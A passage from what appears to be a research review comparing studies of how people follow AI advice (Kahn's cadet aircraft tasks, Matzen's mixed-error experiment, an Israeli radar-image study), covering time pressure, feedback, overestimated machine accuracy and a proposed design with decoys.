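| Layered review | None | None | None | Advice from one source, but no later reviewer |
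| Deception | None | None | None | None |

Kahn and colleagues come closest to testing time pressure, but every cadet worked under a time limit and the paper does not compare the 10-second and 7-second tasks. The results therefore can't show whether a shorter deadline made cadets more likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets received feedback on their own answers in the practice trials, and they did not learn during the main task whether the AI had been right.

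Participants in Matzen's mixed-error experiment had to judge the machine's accuracy without feedback. Of the 208 participants, 68 estimated it correctly, 98 underestimated it, and 42 overestimated it. With the machine that was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy responded correctly to 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. Overestimating the machine may have made people careless, but people who overlooked its errors would also have had less reason to doubt it.

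None of the four studies included an opponent who was trying to deceive the machine or the person. The distractors in the radar images were meant to make the task difficult, not to exploit a weakness in the software. In the harder aircraft tasks, the researchers completely hid one identifying feature, which somewhat resembles denial. But Kahn and colleagues left those tasks out of their analysis of wrong advice because people could not have checked whether the advice was right.

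The Israeli design would be fairly easy to extend. Researchers could replace some distractors with decoys that fool the software, tell half the analysts after each image which marks were correct, and introduce a new kind of decoy halfway through. They would also need to report results for marked and unmarked objects separately, and to record what the analysts would have decided without the marks.
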